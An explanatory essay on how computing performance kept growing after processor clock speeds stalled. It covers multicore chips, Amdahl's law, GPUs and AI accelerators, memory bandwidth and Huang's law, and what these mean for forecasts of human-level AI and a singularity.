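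So a machine organized like a brain could double its thinking speed many times on processors whose clocks never improved. The number of doublings depends on how quickly the processors can exchange results, which would become the bottleneck well before the 20 million cycles ran out. The stall removes the simplest source of speed for a speed explosion, but parallel processing can still provide more as long as the thinking can be divided among processors.

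### Matching a brain's total capacity

Kurzweil's and Moravec's hardware dates rest on comparing total operations per second, so they don't depend on machines thinking faster than people. Brains reach a high total with very slow parts. At one calculation per cycle, Kurzweil's 20 million billion calculations a second would take 5 million processors at 4 gigahertz. If clocks had stayed on their old trend and reached 1,300 gigahertz by 2026, about 15,000 would have been enough. The stall multiplied the number of processors needed by more than 300, which greatly affects the price but not whether a machine can reach the total.

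Supercomputers provide a direct test of whether total computing capacity can keep growing without faster clocks. Tyler Emerson, who defended Kurzweil in the comments on John Q's review, mentioned that Japan planned to build a machine by 2011 that would perform 10^16 calculations a second, Kurzweil's 2005 estimate for a brain. Japan's K computer passed that speed in November 2011. It used about 700,000 processor cores, eight to a chip, running at only 2 gigahertz, about half the speed of Intel's fastest Pentium 4. The forecast of total capacity came true on time despite seven years without faster clocks. The K computer cost far more than $1,000, so it provides little evidence about price.

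Piero Scaruffi's argument that a singularity isn't coming any time soon shows how easily clock speed gets confused with total instructions per second. As part of his evidence, he notes that the desktop chips he found were some 200 times slower than a terahertz. He compares them with KiloCore, an experimental chip from the University of California, Davis, that could execute 1.78 trillion instructions a second. But that figure is the combined output of 1,000 small processors, each of which ran at less than half the clock speed of the desktop chips. KiloCore would have been slower than those chips on any task that could not be split up.

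### One fast researcher or a thousand

A research laboratory with one scientist who thinks 1,000 times faster than normal has the same total capacity as a laboratory with 1,000 equally able scientists who think at normal speed. Both get 1,000 years of thought per calendar year, and they differ only in serial speed.

If the work consists of 1,000 separate problems that each take an ordinary scientist a year, the fast scientist and the laboratory of 1,000 ordinary scientists both finish in a year. The fast scientist solves one problem about every nine hours. If the work is a single proof that takes an ordinary scientist 50 years, and every step depends on the one before, the fast scientist finishes in about 18 days. The other laboratory still needs 50 years, because only one of its scientists can work on the proof at a time.

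Serial speed is more valuable than extra people, at least when all the work happens inside someone's head, because the fast scientist can do the jobs of all thousand in turn, but they can't match the fast scientist by working in parallel. A group also spends time keeping its members informed, and 1,000 people form almost 500,000 pairs who might need to talk to each other.

The advantage shrinks once the work involves the outside world. If a test chip takes three months to come back from the factory, the fast scientist experiences the delay as 250 years. Thinking more during the wait may help the scientist choose a better test, but it won't supply the result. The thousand lose much less by waiting, and they can build equipment and run experiments with 2,000 hands. They may also disagree with one another, which could expose a wrong idea that the fast scientist might pursue for a subjective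 century.

Most real research lies between the single proof and the 1,000 separate problems. Research could therefore still accelerate greatly if computing got cheaper but not faster, because many machine researchers could work in parallel. The acceleration would be less abrupt than in Yudkowsky's series, because some chains of reasoning would take as long as ever. The stall counts more against forecasts of a singularity within a few years of human-level AI than against forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive.

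### Whether price-performance is the right measure

Kurzweil responds to the stall by arguing that the relevant measure has always been how much computing a dollar buys, not clock speed. Muehlhauser and Rieber find this reasonable, since most people care about what they can do with a computer, not the details of its processor. Kurzweil was already using this measure in 2001, and Moravec used it before him, so Kurzweil did not invent it to explain away the stall.

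Brooks objected that the thing being measured had changed in an updated version of Kurzweil's chart, posted by the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson. The points after 2010 were multicore processors, and the last two were GPUs, which perform huge numbers of additions and multiplications but suit only some problems. Brooks accepted that the curve was still exponential but called it "a bit of a sleight of hand" because multicore chips had kept operations per second growing without making a simple program run proportionately faster.

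Brooks is right that almost any program could use a calculation per second bought in 1995, and that this was no longer true of one bought in 2015. This is a strong objection to treating the chart as a record of computers in general getting faster. It is a weaker objection to a forecast about brains, which are parallel, especially as Kurzweil's figures from 2000 onward counted only the simple operations of a neural network, which GPUs do well. Brooks credited deep learning, which uses large artificial neural networks, with great progress in speech and image recognition. He thought GPU manufacturers were lucky that their chips suited such networks.

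Brooks also thought that the end of easy improvement could help computing. For decades, ordinary processors had overtaken unusual machines within a few years. His examples include the Connection Machine, a highly parallel computer from MIT's AI laboratory. When ordinary processors improve more slowly, a new design has time to succeed. This is nearly the opposite of the skeptics' argument, and it resembles Kurzweil's claim that money moves to new methods when an old one levels off.

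The forecast of a sharp acceleration may not depend on computing improving indefinitely. Another commenter on John Q's post, Brett Bellmore, pointed out that the acceleration is supposed to begin only when AI tools can improve themselves. Until then, human engineers set the pace. On this view, hardware has to keep improving only until that point, and the machines would then have to sustain any further progress. The forecast is therefore much less vulnerable to the end of any particular trend, but nobody can date the acceleration without knowing how much computing is enough to start it.

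## What multicore processors could and could not recover

When faster clocks began to use too much power, chipmakers used their extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Intel and AMD both released their first dual-core chips for ordinary computers in 2005. Extra cores kept a chip's total computing speed growing, but a program runs faster only if programmers can split its work among the cores.

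### Two slower cores for the power of one

The case for multicore follows from the switching-power formula, P = aCV²f. Because voltage (V) can fall along with clock speed (f), power falls with roughly the cube of clock speed. A core running 20 percent slower therefore uses 0.8³ = 0.51 times the power, and two such cores use 1.02 times the power of the original.

Ramanathan, in *Intel Multi-Core Processors*, a white paper from 2006, gives figures from Intel's laboratory that match this calculation.

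| Design | Power | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| One core at its normal clock speed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One core, 20% faster clock | 1.73 | 1.13 |
| One core, 20% slower clock | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Two cores, 20% slower clock | 1.02 | 1.73 |

Raising the clock speed increased performance by 13 percent but power use by 73 percent. Adding a second core and slowing both increased performance by 73 percent with almost no extra power. But this performance gain was calculated by doubling the performance of one slowed core, which assumes that both cores are always busy and never wait for each other.

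Intel's Shekhar Borkar proposed going much further in *Thousand Core Chips* (2007). He assumed that a core at half its clock speed could run on 0.7 times the voltage and so use 0.5 × 0.7² ≈ 0.25 times the power. Four such cores could do twice the work of one full-speed core using the same power.

Borkar also pointed out that large cores use their transistors poorly. Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb, says that a core's performance grows with the square root of its size, so doubling its logic makes it only about 40 percent faster. Two cores can deliver 70 to 80 percent more performance than one. Borkar compared 12 large cores with 144 small ones, each a twelfth of the size and about 0.3 times as fast. The small cores' combined speed is about 43 times that of one large core, compared with 12 times for the 12 large cores.

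Chipmakers could not keep cutting the voltage to free up power for more cores. In ACM Queue's *The Future of Microprocessors*, Kunle Olukotun and Lance Hammond suggested halving the voltage along with the clock speed, but warned that transistors need a minimum voltage, and processors in 2005 were already close to it. At a constant voltage, each new generation fits twice as many cores on a chip, but only about 1.4 times as many can run at once within a fixed power budget.

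### Programs written for one core

For decades, old programs ran faster on new computers. The programmer Herb Sutter warned in *The Free Lunch Is Over* (2005) that this was ending. Had the trend before 2003 continued, Intel would have been selling a 10-gigahertz processor by early 2005. It was offering more cores instead, but most programs had a single thread, or sequence of instructions, which can use only one core at a time. Such a program could use at most a hundredth of the computing power of a 100-core chip. Sutter noted that a second core might still help most users by running background software, such as spyware, that was slowing down the first.

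Even a program with several threads does not usually run twice as fast on two cores. The cores have to keep their copies of shared data consistent, and threads often wait for one another's results. *Software and the Concurrency Revolution* (Sutter and Larus, 2005) predicted that existing desktop programs would not get much faster. They might even get slightly slower, since designers were simplifying cores and lowering their clock speeds to save power.

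Sutter and Larus were more hopeful about servers, the computers that answer requests over a network. A web server runs thousands of copies of the same code for different visitors, who mostly need different data, so it can spread the copies across cores without changing how it handles each visitor. Each visitor may wait slightly longer on a slower core, but the server handles more visitors in total. Sun's Niagara server chip fit eight simple cores in a space that would have held two of the company's larger ones.

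A desktop program usually does one job for one person, and its parts share data in complicated ways. Suppose a program moves money by adding it to one account and then subtracting it from another. A second thread that reads both accounts between the two steps will count the money twice. Programmers can prevent this with locks, which make other threads wait. But if one thread has locked account A and needs B, while another has locked B and needs A, both wait forever. Two pieces of code that each use locks correctly can therefore fail when combined. Sutter had met many teams whose programs worked at site after site until a customer bought a machine with more than one processor.

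Programmers could not rely on compilers to split ordinary programs across cores. Sutter and Larus reported that automatic splitting had worked poorly, partly because programmers had chosen methods that proceed one step at a time.

Programmers had also come to rely on faster processors to make up for less efficient software. Larus wrote a program in both C and the newer language C# that only displays "Hello World". The C# version used about five times as much memory. He also cited an analysis of a business program that made 268 calls to smaller routines to convert one date from one format to another. Richer languages made programming faster and less prone to error, and faster processors used to hide the overhead. After the stall, removing some of this overhead became one of the few ways to speed up a program that could not use more cores.

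### Amdahl's law

The limit on what extra cores can do long predates multicore chips. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, defended the single processor against people who had claimed for over a decade that single computers had reached their limits. The industry mostly followed his advice for nearly forty years.

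Suppose that a program takes one hour on one core, and that programmers can split a share p of its work evenly among n cores. The rest, 1 − p, still takes as long as before, while the split part takes p/n. The new time is (1 − p) + p/n hours, so the program runs faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

With p = 0.9 and 8 cores,

S = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/8) = 1 / 0.2125 ≈ 4.7.

However many cores there are, the remaining tenth of the work still takes six minutes, so the program can never run more than 10 times as fast. With p = 0.999 and 1,000 cores,

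S = 1 / (0.001 + 0.000999) ≈ 500.

Here a thousandth of the work is enough to waste half of the machine.

| Share that can be split (p) | 2 cores | 8 cores | 64 cores | 1,000 cores | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 39 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 60 | 500 | 1,000 |

By Amdahl's law, a program finishes sooner on Intel's two slower cores than on one fast core only if more than 26 percent of its work is split between them. Each core runs at 0.87 times the original speed, so (1 − p) + p/2 must be less than 0.87, where p is the share of the work that is split. A program that has not been split runs 13 percent slower.

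The same problem affects Borkar's 144 small cores. They have far more total speed than his 12 large ones, but when he modeled each chip running a single application, the large cores performed better. The small cores outperformed them as he added more applications.

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size, but people often use a bigger machine to do a bigger job. A weather simulation might have one hour of work that cannot be split among cores and nine hours that can. On 8 cores it takes 2.1 hours instead of 10. If the forecasters use the 8 cores to simulate the weather in eight times as much detail, the run takes 10 hours again, but it would take 73 hours on one core. The speedup on the larger job is 7.3, and it keeps growing as they add cores and detail. This helps people who want more output, but not those who want the same answer sooner. Sutter illustrates the difference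 with the old observation that nine women cannot produce one baby in a month but can produce nine babies in nine months.

### Knuth's and Patterson's doubts

Some prominent computer scientists doubted that software would ever make good use of multicore chips. In *Interview with Donald Knuth* (Binstock and Knuth, April 2008), Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, complained that hardware designers seemed to have "run out of ideas" and wanted to pass the blame to programmers. He had written well over a thousand programs and could not think of five that parallel processing would have noticeably improved. His own computer had two processors, and he used both for only a few minutes a week.

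Knuth said he was judging by his own work. He granted that parallel machines suited graphics, code-breaking, image scanning and the simulation of physical and biological processes, and that they would probably improve web browsing. But he objected that each of these uses needs special techniques, which programmers must rewrite every few years as the hardware changes.

David Patterson, a computer architect at Berkeley, compared the switch to multicore chips with a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game. insideHPC's *Patterson* (2010) quotes him explaining that the industry had switched without knowing how people would program the new chips. He listed eleven companies that had bet on parallel computers and disappeared, including Thinking Machines, which built the Connection Machine. In a talk abstract in *Cobwebs in a Virtual Brain*, Patterson calls the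 move to parallel chips "actually a retreat" from the harder task of making single processors faster.

### Two forecasts from 2011

Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, asked whether processors in 2024 would be 32 times as fast as those of 2008, as five doublings of the core count would suggest. They used data on 152 processors to work out the best performance a core could deliver for a given power and area. They then projected how these cores would perform over five generations of smaller transistors, using either the industry roadmap or more cautious assumptions from Borkar.

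"Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling" describes a search, for each generation of chip technology, for the best chip that would fit the power and area of four Intel cores of the time, 125 watts and 111 square millimeters. It tested the designs on a model of 12 highly parallel programs, in which between 75% and 99.99% of the work could run in parallel.

| Assumptions | End of forecast | Average speedup | Growth per year |
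|---|---|---|---|
| Industry roadmap | 2024 | 7.9 times | 16% |
| Cautious | 2018 | 3.7 times | 14% |

The "nearly 24-fold gap" in the study's abstract is the difference between a 32-fold and a 7.9-fold speedup, a ratio of about four. Under the roadmap's assumptions, more than half of the chip would have to stay switched off by the last generation.

Power was only part of the problem. When the researchers raised p to 0.99 but kept the power limit, most programs still reached only about 15 times their original speed. When they allowed practically unlimited power but left the programs unchanged, eight of the twelve sped up no more than tenfold. A graphics program did much better, and the best chip for it had 4,864 cores, with only 8 percent of its area dark.

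In its 2011 report, the National Research Council used a simpler method, extending the old growth of single processors, about a hundredfold per decade, and comparing it with a roadmap forecast of about twofold. The gap was already tenfold in 2010, and the committee expected it to reach a hundredfold by 2020. Its chart used clock speed as a proxy for performance, and its rounded growth rates imply a 2020 gap of about 500-fold. Still, the benchmark growth rates in Hennessy and colleagues' textbook imply a gap of almost exactly a hundredfold that year.

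The committee knew of no alternative to parallel computing, but it found no convincing general way to program parallel machines. Developers could use two or even four cores by giving each a separate task, but they mostly had not learned to split a single task among cores.

### Core counts since 2005

AMD's first dual-core server chips, from April 2005, ran at up to 2.2 gigahertz and used up to 95 watts. Its EPYC 9965, from October 2024, has 192 cores, a standard clock speed of 2.25 gigahertz and a power rating of 500 watts. Between the two, the number of cores doubled about every three years, while the standard clock speed hardly changed. AMD and Intel both planned server chips with more than 250 cores for 2026.

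Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues had suggested that extra cores might stop being the main source of improvement as early as 2014. Manufacturers kept adding cores, partly by letting chips use more power and silicon. The researchers' prediction about power was more accurate. They expected typical designs to have fewer than 64 cores in 125 watts, and the EPYC 9965 has 48 for every 125 watts.

Desktop computers changed more slowly. Intel introduced a quad-core desktop chip in late 2006, and its mainstream desktop processors still had at most four cores until 2017. Weak competition from AMD was probably one reason, but few desktop programs could have used more cores.

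Software adapted where the work divided easily. Google's Chrome browser, released five months after Knuth's interview, ran web pages in separate processes that could use different cores. The C++ standard, which did not mention threads when Sutter complained about it, added support for them in 2011. Python, one of the most popular languages, normally let only one thread run Python code at a time, and an experimental version without this restriction arrived only in 2024.

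Extra cores did not make up for the loss of faster clocks, which had supplied half of the growth that Kurzweil described in the 1990s. By Pollack's rule, doubling a core's transistors and its clock speed made it about 1.4 × 2 = 2.8 times as fast. Doubling the number of cores at a constant clock speed at most doubles performance, and only for work that splits perfectly between them.

Web services, databases, scientific simulations, image processing and the compiling of large programs gained the most from multicore processors, because they consist of many pieces that cores can handle separately. Programs in which each step needs the result of the one before, such as Knuth's typesetting program TeX, gained only from the slower improvement of single cores. Programs that repeat the same simple arithmetic on large amounts of data could gain more from a GPU than from a multicore processor. Sutter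 notes in *Welcome to the Jungle* that many home computers could already do hundreds or thousands of things at once if a program could use the GPU.

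## How GPUs and AI chips kept computing speed growing

Engineers designed the graphics processing unit, or GPU, for work that splits into thousands of nearly identical pieces. To draw one frame of a video game, a computer does nearly the same arithmetic for each of about two million dots on the screen. Neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic, so AI researchers kept getting faster machines after clock speeds stalled. But much of the gain came from calculating with less precise numbers, and chipmakers can reduce precision only a few more times.

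### Thousands of simple arithmetic units

An ordinary processor core uses most of its transistors to make one thread run fast. Some predict branches, some find instructions that can run together, and many more form the caches. A GPU has much less of this circuitry and many more arithmetic units. It sends each instruction to a group of units, which carry it out on different data. It also keeps thousands of threads ready, so when some are waiting for data, the units can work on others.

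A GPU's peak speed is

arithmetic units × operations per cycle × clock speed.

Nvidia's H100, a GPU for data centers released in 2022, has 16,896 units for 32-bit numbers. Each can multiply two numbers and add a third in one cycle, which counts as two operations. The clock reaches about 1.98 gigahertz, so the peak speed is

16,896 × 2 × 1.98 billion ≈ 67 trillion operations a second.

That clock is only half as fast as the 4 gigahertz that Intel gave up on in 2004.

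Using many identical units also makes large chips easier to manufacture. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, point out that the H100's silicon contains 18,432 of these units. Nvidia can switch off defective ones and still sell the chip, whereas in Moore's 1965 calculation a single defect ruined the whole circuit.

### A billion independent multiplications

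An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that a layer of 1,000 neurons receives 1,000 inputs and processes 1,000 examples at once. The computer then has to multiply two matrices, or tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The product has a million entries, and each entry needs 1,000 multiplications, which makes

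1,000³ = 1 billion.

These multiplications don't depend on one another, so a billion arithmetic units could do them all at once. The units can then add the 1,000 results for each entry in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, reaching the total in ten steps. About two billion operations therefore take only eleven sequential steps, so Amdahl's law hardly limits the calculation. It still limits the network as a whole, because each layer uses the output of the one before, and each round of training starts from the previous round's weights.

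### From games to neural networks

Early GPUs had separate circuits for different stages of drawing, and anyone who wanted to use them for other calculations had to write those calculations as graphics operations. In 2006 Nvidia switched to a design with one general kind of arithmetic unit. In 2007 it released CUDA, which let people program these units in a version of the C language.

Two years later, *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) gave the limit on clock speeds as one reason to try GPUs. The Stanford researchers worked on unsupervised learning, in which a network finds patterns in unlabeled data. Each small update to the weights depended on the one before, so they used a graphics card with 240 arithmetic units to split up the arithmetic within each update, rather than dividing the examples among processor cores. Moving data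 to and from the card could take longer than the arithmetic, so they kept the weights in the card's memory and sent it examples in large batches.

They timed the card as it processed a million small pieces of photographs, using networks of four sizes. For comparison, they ran highly optimized software on a 3.16-gigahertz dual-core processor.

| Weights in the network | One core | Two cores | GPU | GPU speedup over two cores |
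|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 9 minutes | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 |
| 4.2 million | 61 minutes | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 |
| 37 million | 48 hours | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 |
| 45 million | 62 hours | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 |

The second core saved 12 to 46 percent of the time, and the GPU saved at least 92 percent. The largest speedups probably overstate the GPU's advantage, though. Between the second and third rows, the network grows about ninefold and the GPU takes 7.5 times as long, but the two cores take 31 times as long. The processor evidently handled large networks badly, perhaps because they no longer fit in its cache. The GPU's advantage was smaller in the other tests. It was about 10 times faster for networks with many small matrices and 5 to 15 times faster for a different learning method. Even so, the researchers could train a network of about 100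 million weights in around a day instead of several weeks.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto used two gaming GPUs to train a network that recognized objects in photographs. Each GPU had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so the researchers split the network between the two. It had 60 million weights, and training it on 1.2 million labeled images took five to six days. In that year's ImageNet contest, the correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Within a few years, most AI researchers were training their networks on GPUs.

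### Dally's accounting of a thousandfold gain

In 2023 Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told a conference of chip engineers that a single Nvidia GPU had become about 1,000 times faster in ten years at inference, which means running a trained network. *Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt's article on Nvidia's blog, gives Dally's breakdown of the gain. Dally (2024) extended the breakdown to the company's B200 chip in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*.

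| Source of the gain | 2012–2023 | Doublings | 2012–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 times | 4.0 | 32 times |
| Specialized instructions | 12.5 times | 3.6 | 12.5 times |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 times | 1.3 | 3 times |
| Sparsity | 2 times | 1.0 | 2 times |
| Larger chips | – | – | 2 times |
| All together | 1,000 times | 10 | 4,800 times |

These are a vendor's figures for the peak speed of its own products, and they use the number format in which each chip is fastest. The first chip in the series, the K20X of 2012, performed 3.94 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers. The H100's 4,000 trillion is for 8-bit numbers, and only when half of the weights are zero. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, speed rose 17-fold, from 3.94 trillion to 67 trillion operations a second.

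**Smaller number formats** contributed most to the growth in speed. Multiplying two 32-digit binary numbers by hand takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 single-digit products, but multiplying two 8-digit numbers takes only 64. A circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers can therefore be about one-sixteenth the size of a 32-bit one, so more of them fit on a chip. Neural networks still work with the less precise numbers because each neuron adds up many products, and the rounding errors partly cancel.

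The B200 can use 4-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible values. Chipmakers can halve the number of bits twice more before they reach one bit. The step from 8 bits to 4 doubled the speed, so two more such steps would quadruple it. Even if those steps brought the same 16-fold gain as the reduction from 32 bits to 8, chipmakers could not repeat it. A network of 1-bit numbers might also need more weights to be as accurate, which would offset some of the gain.

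**Specialized instructions** save the energy that a chip spends on preparing to calculate. Dally's slides estimate that fetching an instruction and its data took 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an older type of chip, while one 16-bit multiplication and addition took 1.5. About 95 percent of the energy therefore went into preparation. In 2017 Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores, units that multiply two small matrices in response to a single instruction. One such instruction performs 64 multiplications and additions, which use 110 picojoules, for the same 30 picojoules of preparation. The energy per multiplication and addition falls from 31.5 picojoules to

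(110 + 30) ÷ 64 ≈ 2.2 picojoules,

a 14-fold saving. Little of this waste is left to remove, since eliminating the last 30 picojoules would make the chip only about 1.3 times as efficient.

**The manufacturing process** improved from the "28-nanometer" generation to the "5-nanometer" one. If those names were true measurements and Dennard scaling had still worked, transistors 5.6 times smaller would have delivered about 175 times (5.6³) as much computing for the same area and power. Dally attributes only a factor of 2.5 to the process. GPU clocks rose from 0.73 gigahertz in the K20X to almost 2 in the H100. They could rise because they started well below the speed at which heat had stopped ordinary processors from getting faster, but they have much less room to rise now.

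**Sparsity** means that many of a network's weights are zero, so the chip can skip them. Nvidia's chips double their peak speed when at least two weights in every group of four are zero. To get this speedup, programmers have to remove half of the weights without making the network noticeably worse, which is not always possible. They might remove more in future networks, but only a limited number of weights are unnecessary.

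The B200 is also twice as large, because Nvidia joined two of the biggest chips its manufacturer could print. Chipmakers can join four or eight, but each doubling needs twice the silicon and, other things being equal, twice the power. By Dally's figures, computing per watt had risen only 1,250-fold by 2024, so a B200 limited to the K20X's power would keep about a quarter of its on-paper speed gain.

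### Measuring 102 datacenter GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT collected data on 102 GPUs that Nvidia sold for data centers between 2007 and 2025. To avoid mixing number formats, they tracked peak speed separately for 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each quantity over time and calculated the doubling time from the slope, both for all the GPUs and for only the fastest one of each year.

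| Quantity | Growth per year, all GPUs | Doubling time, all GPUs | Doubling time, fastest of each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62.3% | 1.43 years | 1.32 years |
| FP32 speed | 51.4% | 1.67 years | 1.5 years |
| FP64 speed, chips with many 64-bit units | 40.1% | 2.05 years | 2.0 years |
| FP64 speed, chips with few 64-bit units | 20.1% | 3.79 years | – |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 3.29 years | 2.66 years |
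| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 years | 2.68 years |
| Price at launch | 14.8% | 5.03 years | 3.39 years |
| Power | 4.6% | 15 years | 8.45 years |

(The study's first version, from January 2026, gave 1.44 years for FP16 and 1.69 for FP32.)

The FP16 speed of each year's fastest GPU grew 68.7 percent a year, almost as fast as the performance of Intel's desktop processors had grown in the late 1990s. For this one kind of work, GPUs almost restored the pace that ordinary processors had lost. Unlike earlier processors, however, they did not deliver more speed in each generation for about the same money and heat. Launch prices in this group ranged from $1,300 to $55,000, and power consumption rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025.

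For all GPUs, FP16 speed per dollar doubled about every two years and FP32 speed per dollar about every two and a half years. These figures are less certain than those for speed because the researchers found prices for only 68 of the 102 GPUs, large customers negotiate their own prices, and the dollars are not adjusted for inflation.

Some of the steady growth also came from one-time steps. Nvidia's GPUs had no circuits for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so the researchers used 32-bit speeds for the earlier ones. They estimate that 16-bit circuits and Tensor Cores together raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. The fastest chip's speed rose from 0.35 trillion to 2,250 trillion operations a second between 2007 and 2025, which is 12.7 doublings. Without the tenfold step, 9.3 doublings remain, or one every 1.9 years, which is close to the pace of Moore's law.

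The research institute Epoch AI found slower growth, of 36 percent a year for FP16 and 28 percent for FP32, in a wider set of 170 devices. It tracked Tensor Cores separately from ordinary arithmetic units. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the two share limited space on the same chip, so a designer can trade one for the other. Their figures, which combine the two, better show how much faster AI programs could run, but Epoch AI's are more useful for estimating growth without a new kind of arithmetic unit.

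### Waiting for memory

An arithmetic unit can't multiply numbers that haven't arrived yet. GPUs keep most of their data in separate memory chips, and bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between these and the processor, has grown much more slowly than computing speed. A calculation takes at least as long as the slower of two jobs:

time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ peak speed) and (bytes moved ÷ bandwidth).

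In 2007 Nvidia's GPU could perform about 4.5 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory. By 2025 the figure was about 290 for 16-bit operations. In 2016 Nvidia began using high-bandwidth memory in its main datacenter chips, which stacks memory chips beside the processor and connects them with a very wide link. This more than doubled bandwidth, but Tensor Cores soon widened the gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth again.

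Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices can still keep the 2025 chip busy. The computer moves three million numbers of two bytes each and performs two billion operations, or about 330 per byte. But if the network processes one example instead of 1,000, it uses each weight only once and performs about one operation per byte, so the chip runs at about 0.3% of its peak speed.

Language models have this problem when they write, because they produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the simplest kind uses all of its weights for every token. For example, a model with 100 billion 4-bit weights, or 50 gigabytes, might run on Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, which moves 19.2 terabytes of data and performs 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second.

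- Reading the weights takes 50 ÷ 19,200 seconds, or 2.6 milliseconds.
- The 200 billion operations take 0.006 milliseconds.

The arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 percent of the time. Companies reduce the waste by serving many users at once, so the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. In this example, up to about 450 users could share each read before arithmetic became the bottleneck. But no single user would get more than about 380 tokens a second, however many arithmetic units Nvidia added. Splitting the model over several GPUs raises that limit, until the time spent exchanging results cancels the gain.

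Faster arithmetic therefore mostly increases how many copies of a model a company can run, while memory bandwidth does more to determine how fast each copy runs. Arithmetic speed has been doubling in less than two years, but the memory bandwidth of a single GPU takes about three years to double.

### The chips of 2026

Rubin went into full production in 2026. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports $20 billion in sales of Rubin systems in a single quarter. The table compares Nvidia's specifications for Rubin with the highest values in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity.

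| Quantity | Best Nvidia GPU through 2025 | Rubin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit speed | 14,000 | 35,000 | 2.5 times |
| 16-bit speed | 2,250 | 4,000 | 1.8 times |
| 64-bit speed | 67 | 33 | Half |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.7 terabytes a second | 19.2 terabytes a second | 2.5 times |
| Memory size | 270 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes | 1.07 times |

Nvidia's B200 had already reached 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second in 2024. A gain of 1.8 times in two years means a doubling time of about 2.4 years, much longer than the long-term trend of 1.43 years. Nvidia put more of its effort into 4-bit arithmetic, and physicists or weather forecasters who need 64-bit arithmetic get half the peak speed that the H100 offered in 2022.

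Nvidia advertised a larger gain than the one in the table. At the January launch, it promised 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for inference, five times as many as the previous generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. But that figure assumes sparsity, and the one for the older chip, the B200, does not. The B200 reaches 20,000 trillion with sparsity, so the gain is 2.5-fold when both figures assume it.

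Memory also limited Rubin. Amir (2026) reports in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that Nvidia promised a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second in January but later lowered its target. The final figure is 13 percent lower, while the computing speed did not change. Nvidia now also sells racks of Groq chips to speed up the stage in which a model writes its answer. Each rack holds 256 of them (James, *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*). These chips keep data in fast memory on the processor itself, which avoids much of the wait for data but holds far less.

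Google has designed its own chips around matrix multiplication since the mid-2010s, AMD added matrix units to its datacenter GPUs in 2020, and Intel did so in 2022. In 2025 AMD's fastest GPU was 12 percent faster than Nvidia's fastest in 16-bit calculations. The growth therefore does not depend on one company's designs, but the companies all rely on much the same methods.

### Huang's law

The claim that GPUs improve faster than Moore's law is called Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Merritt credits the name to IEEE Spectrum and its popularity to a column in The Wall Street Journal. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* quotes the column's main figure, from Dally, of a 317-fold gain in AI calculations between November 2012 and May 2020, or one doubling every eleven months.

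In a version he presented in 2024, Huang claimed a thousandfold gain in eight years, or a doubling every 0.8 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize it for relying on only five chips and for comparing 16-bit speed at the start with 4-bit speed at the end. The highest growth rate they found was 73 percent a year, for FP16 with sparsity, compared with 138 percent in Huang's version.

Nvidia has since claimed a larger gain, which Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* repeats. The figure cannot describe a single chip. Even at its advertised speed, Rubin is only about 2,400 times as fast as Nvidia's P100 of 2016, so most of the claimed gain must come from something else, such as counting more chips.

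A fair comparison with Moore's law has to include transistor counts. The K20X had about 7.1 billion transistors, while Rubin has 336 billion, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*.

| Quantity | K20X (2012) | Rubin (2026) | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations a second, fastest format | 3.94 trillion | 50,000 trillion | 12,700 times | 1.0 year |
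| Operations a second, ordinary 32-bit units | 3.94 trillion | 130 trillion | 33 times | 2.8 years |
| Transistors | 7.1 billion | 336 billion | 47 times | 2.5 years |

Huang's law therefore holds for how fast GPUs can do the arithmetic that AI needs, but not for GPUs in general. Their ordinary 32-bit speed has grown more slowly than Moore's two-year pace, and so has their transistor count, even though Rubin consists of two chips. More transistors can account for only about 5.6 of the 13.6 doublings in the top row. Most of the others came from using each transistor for simpler and less precise work.

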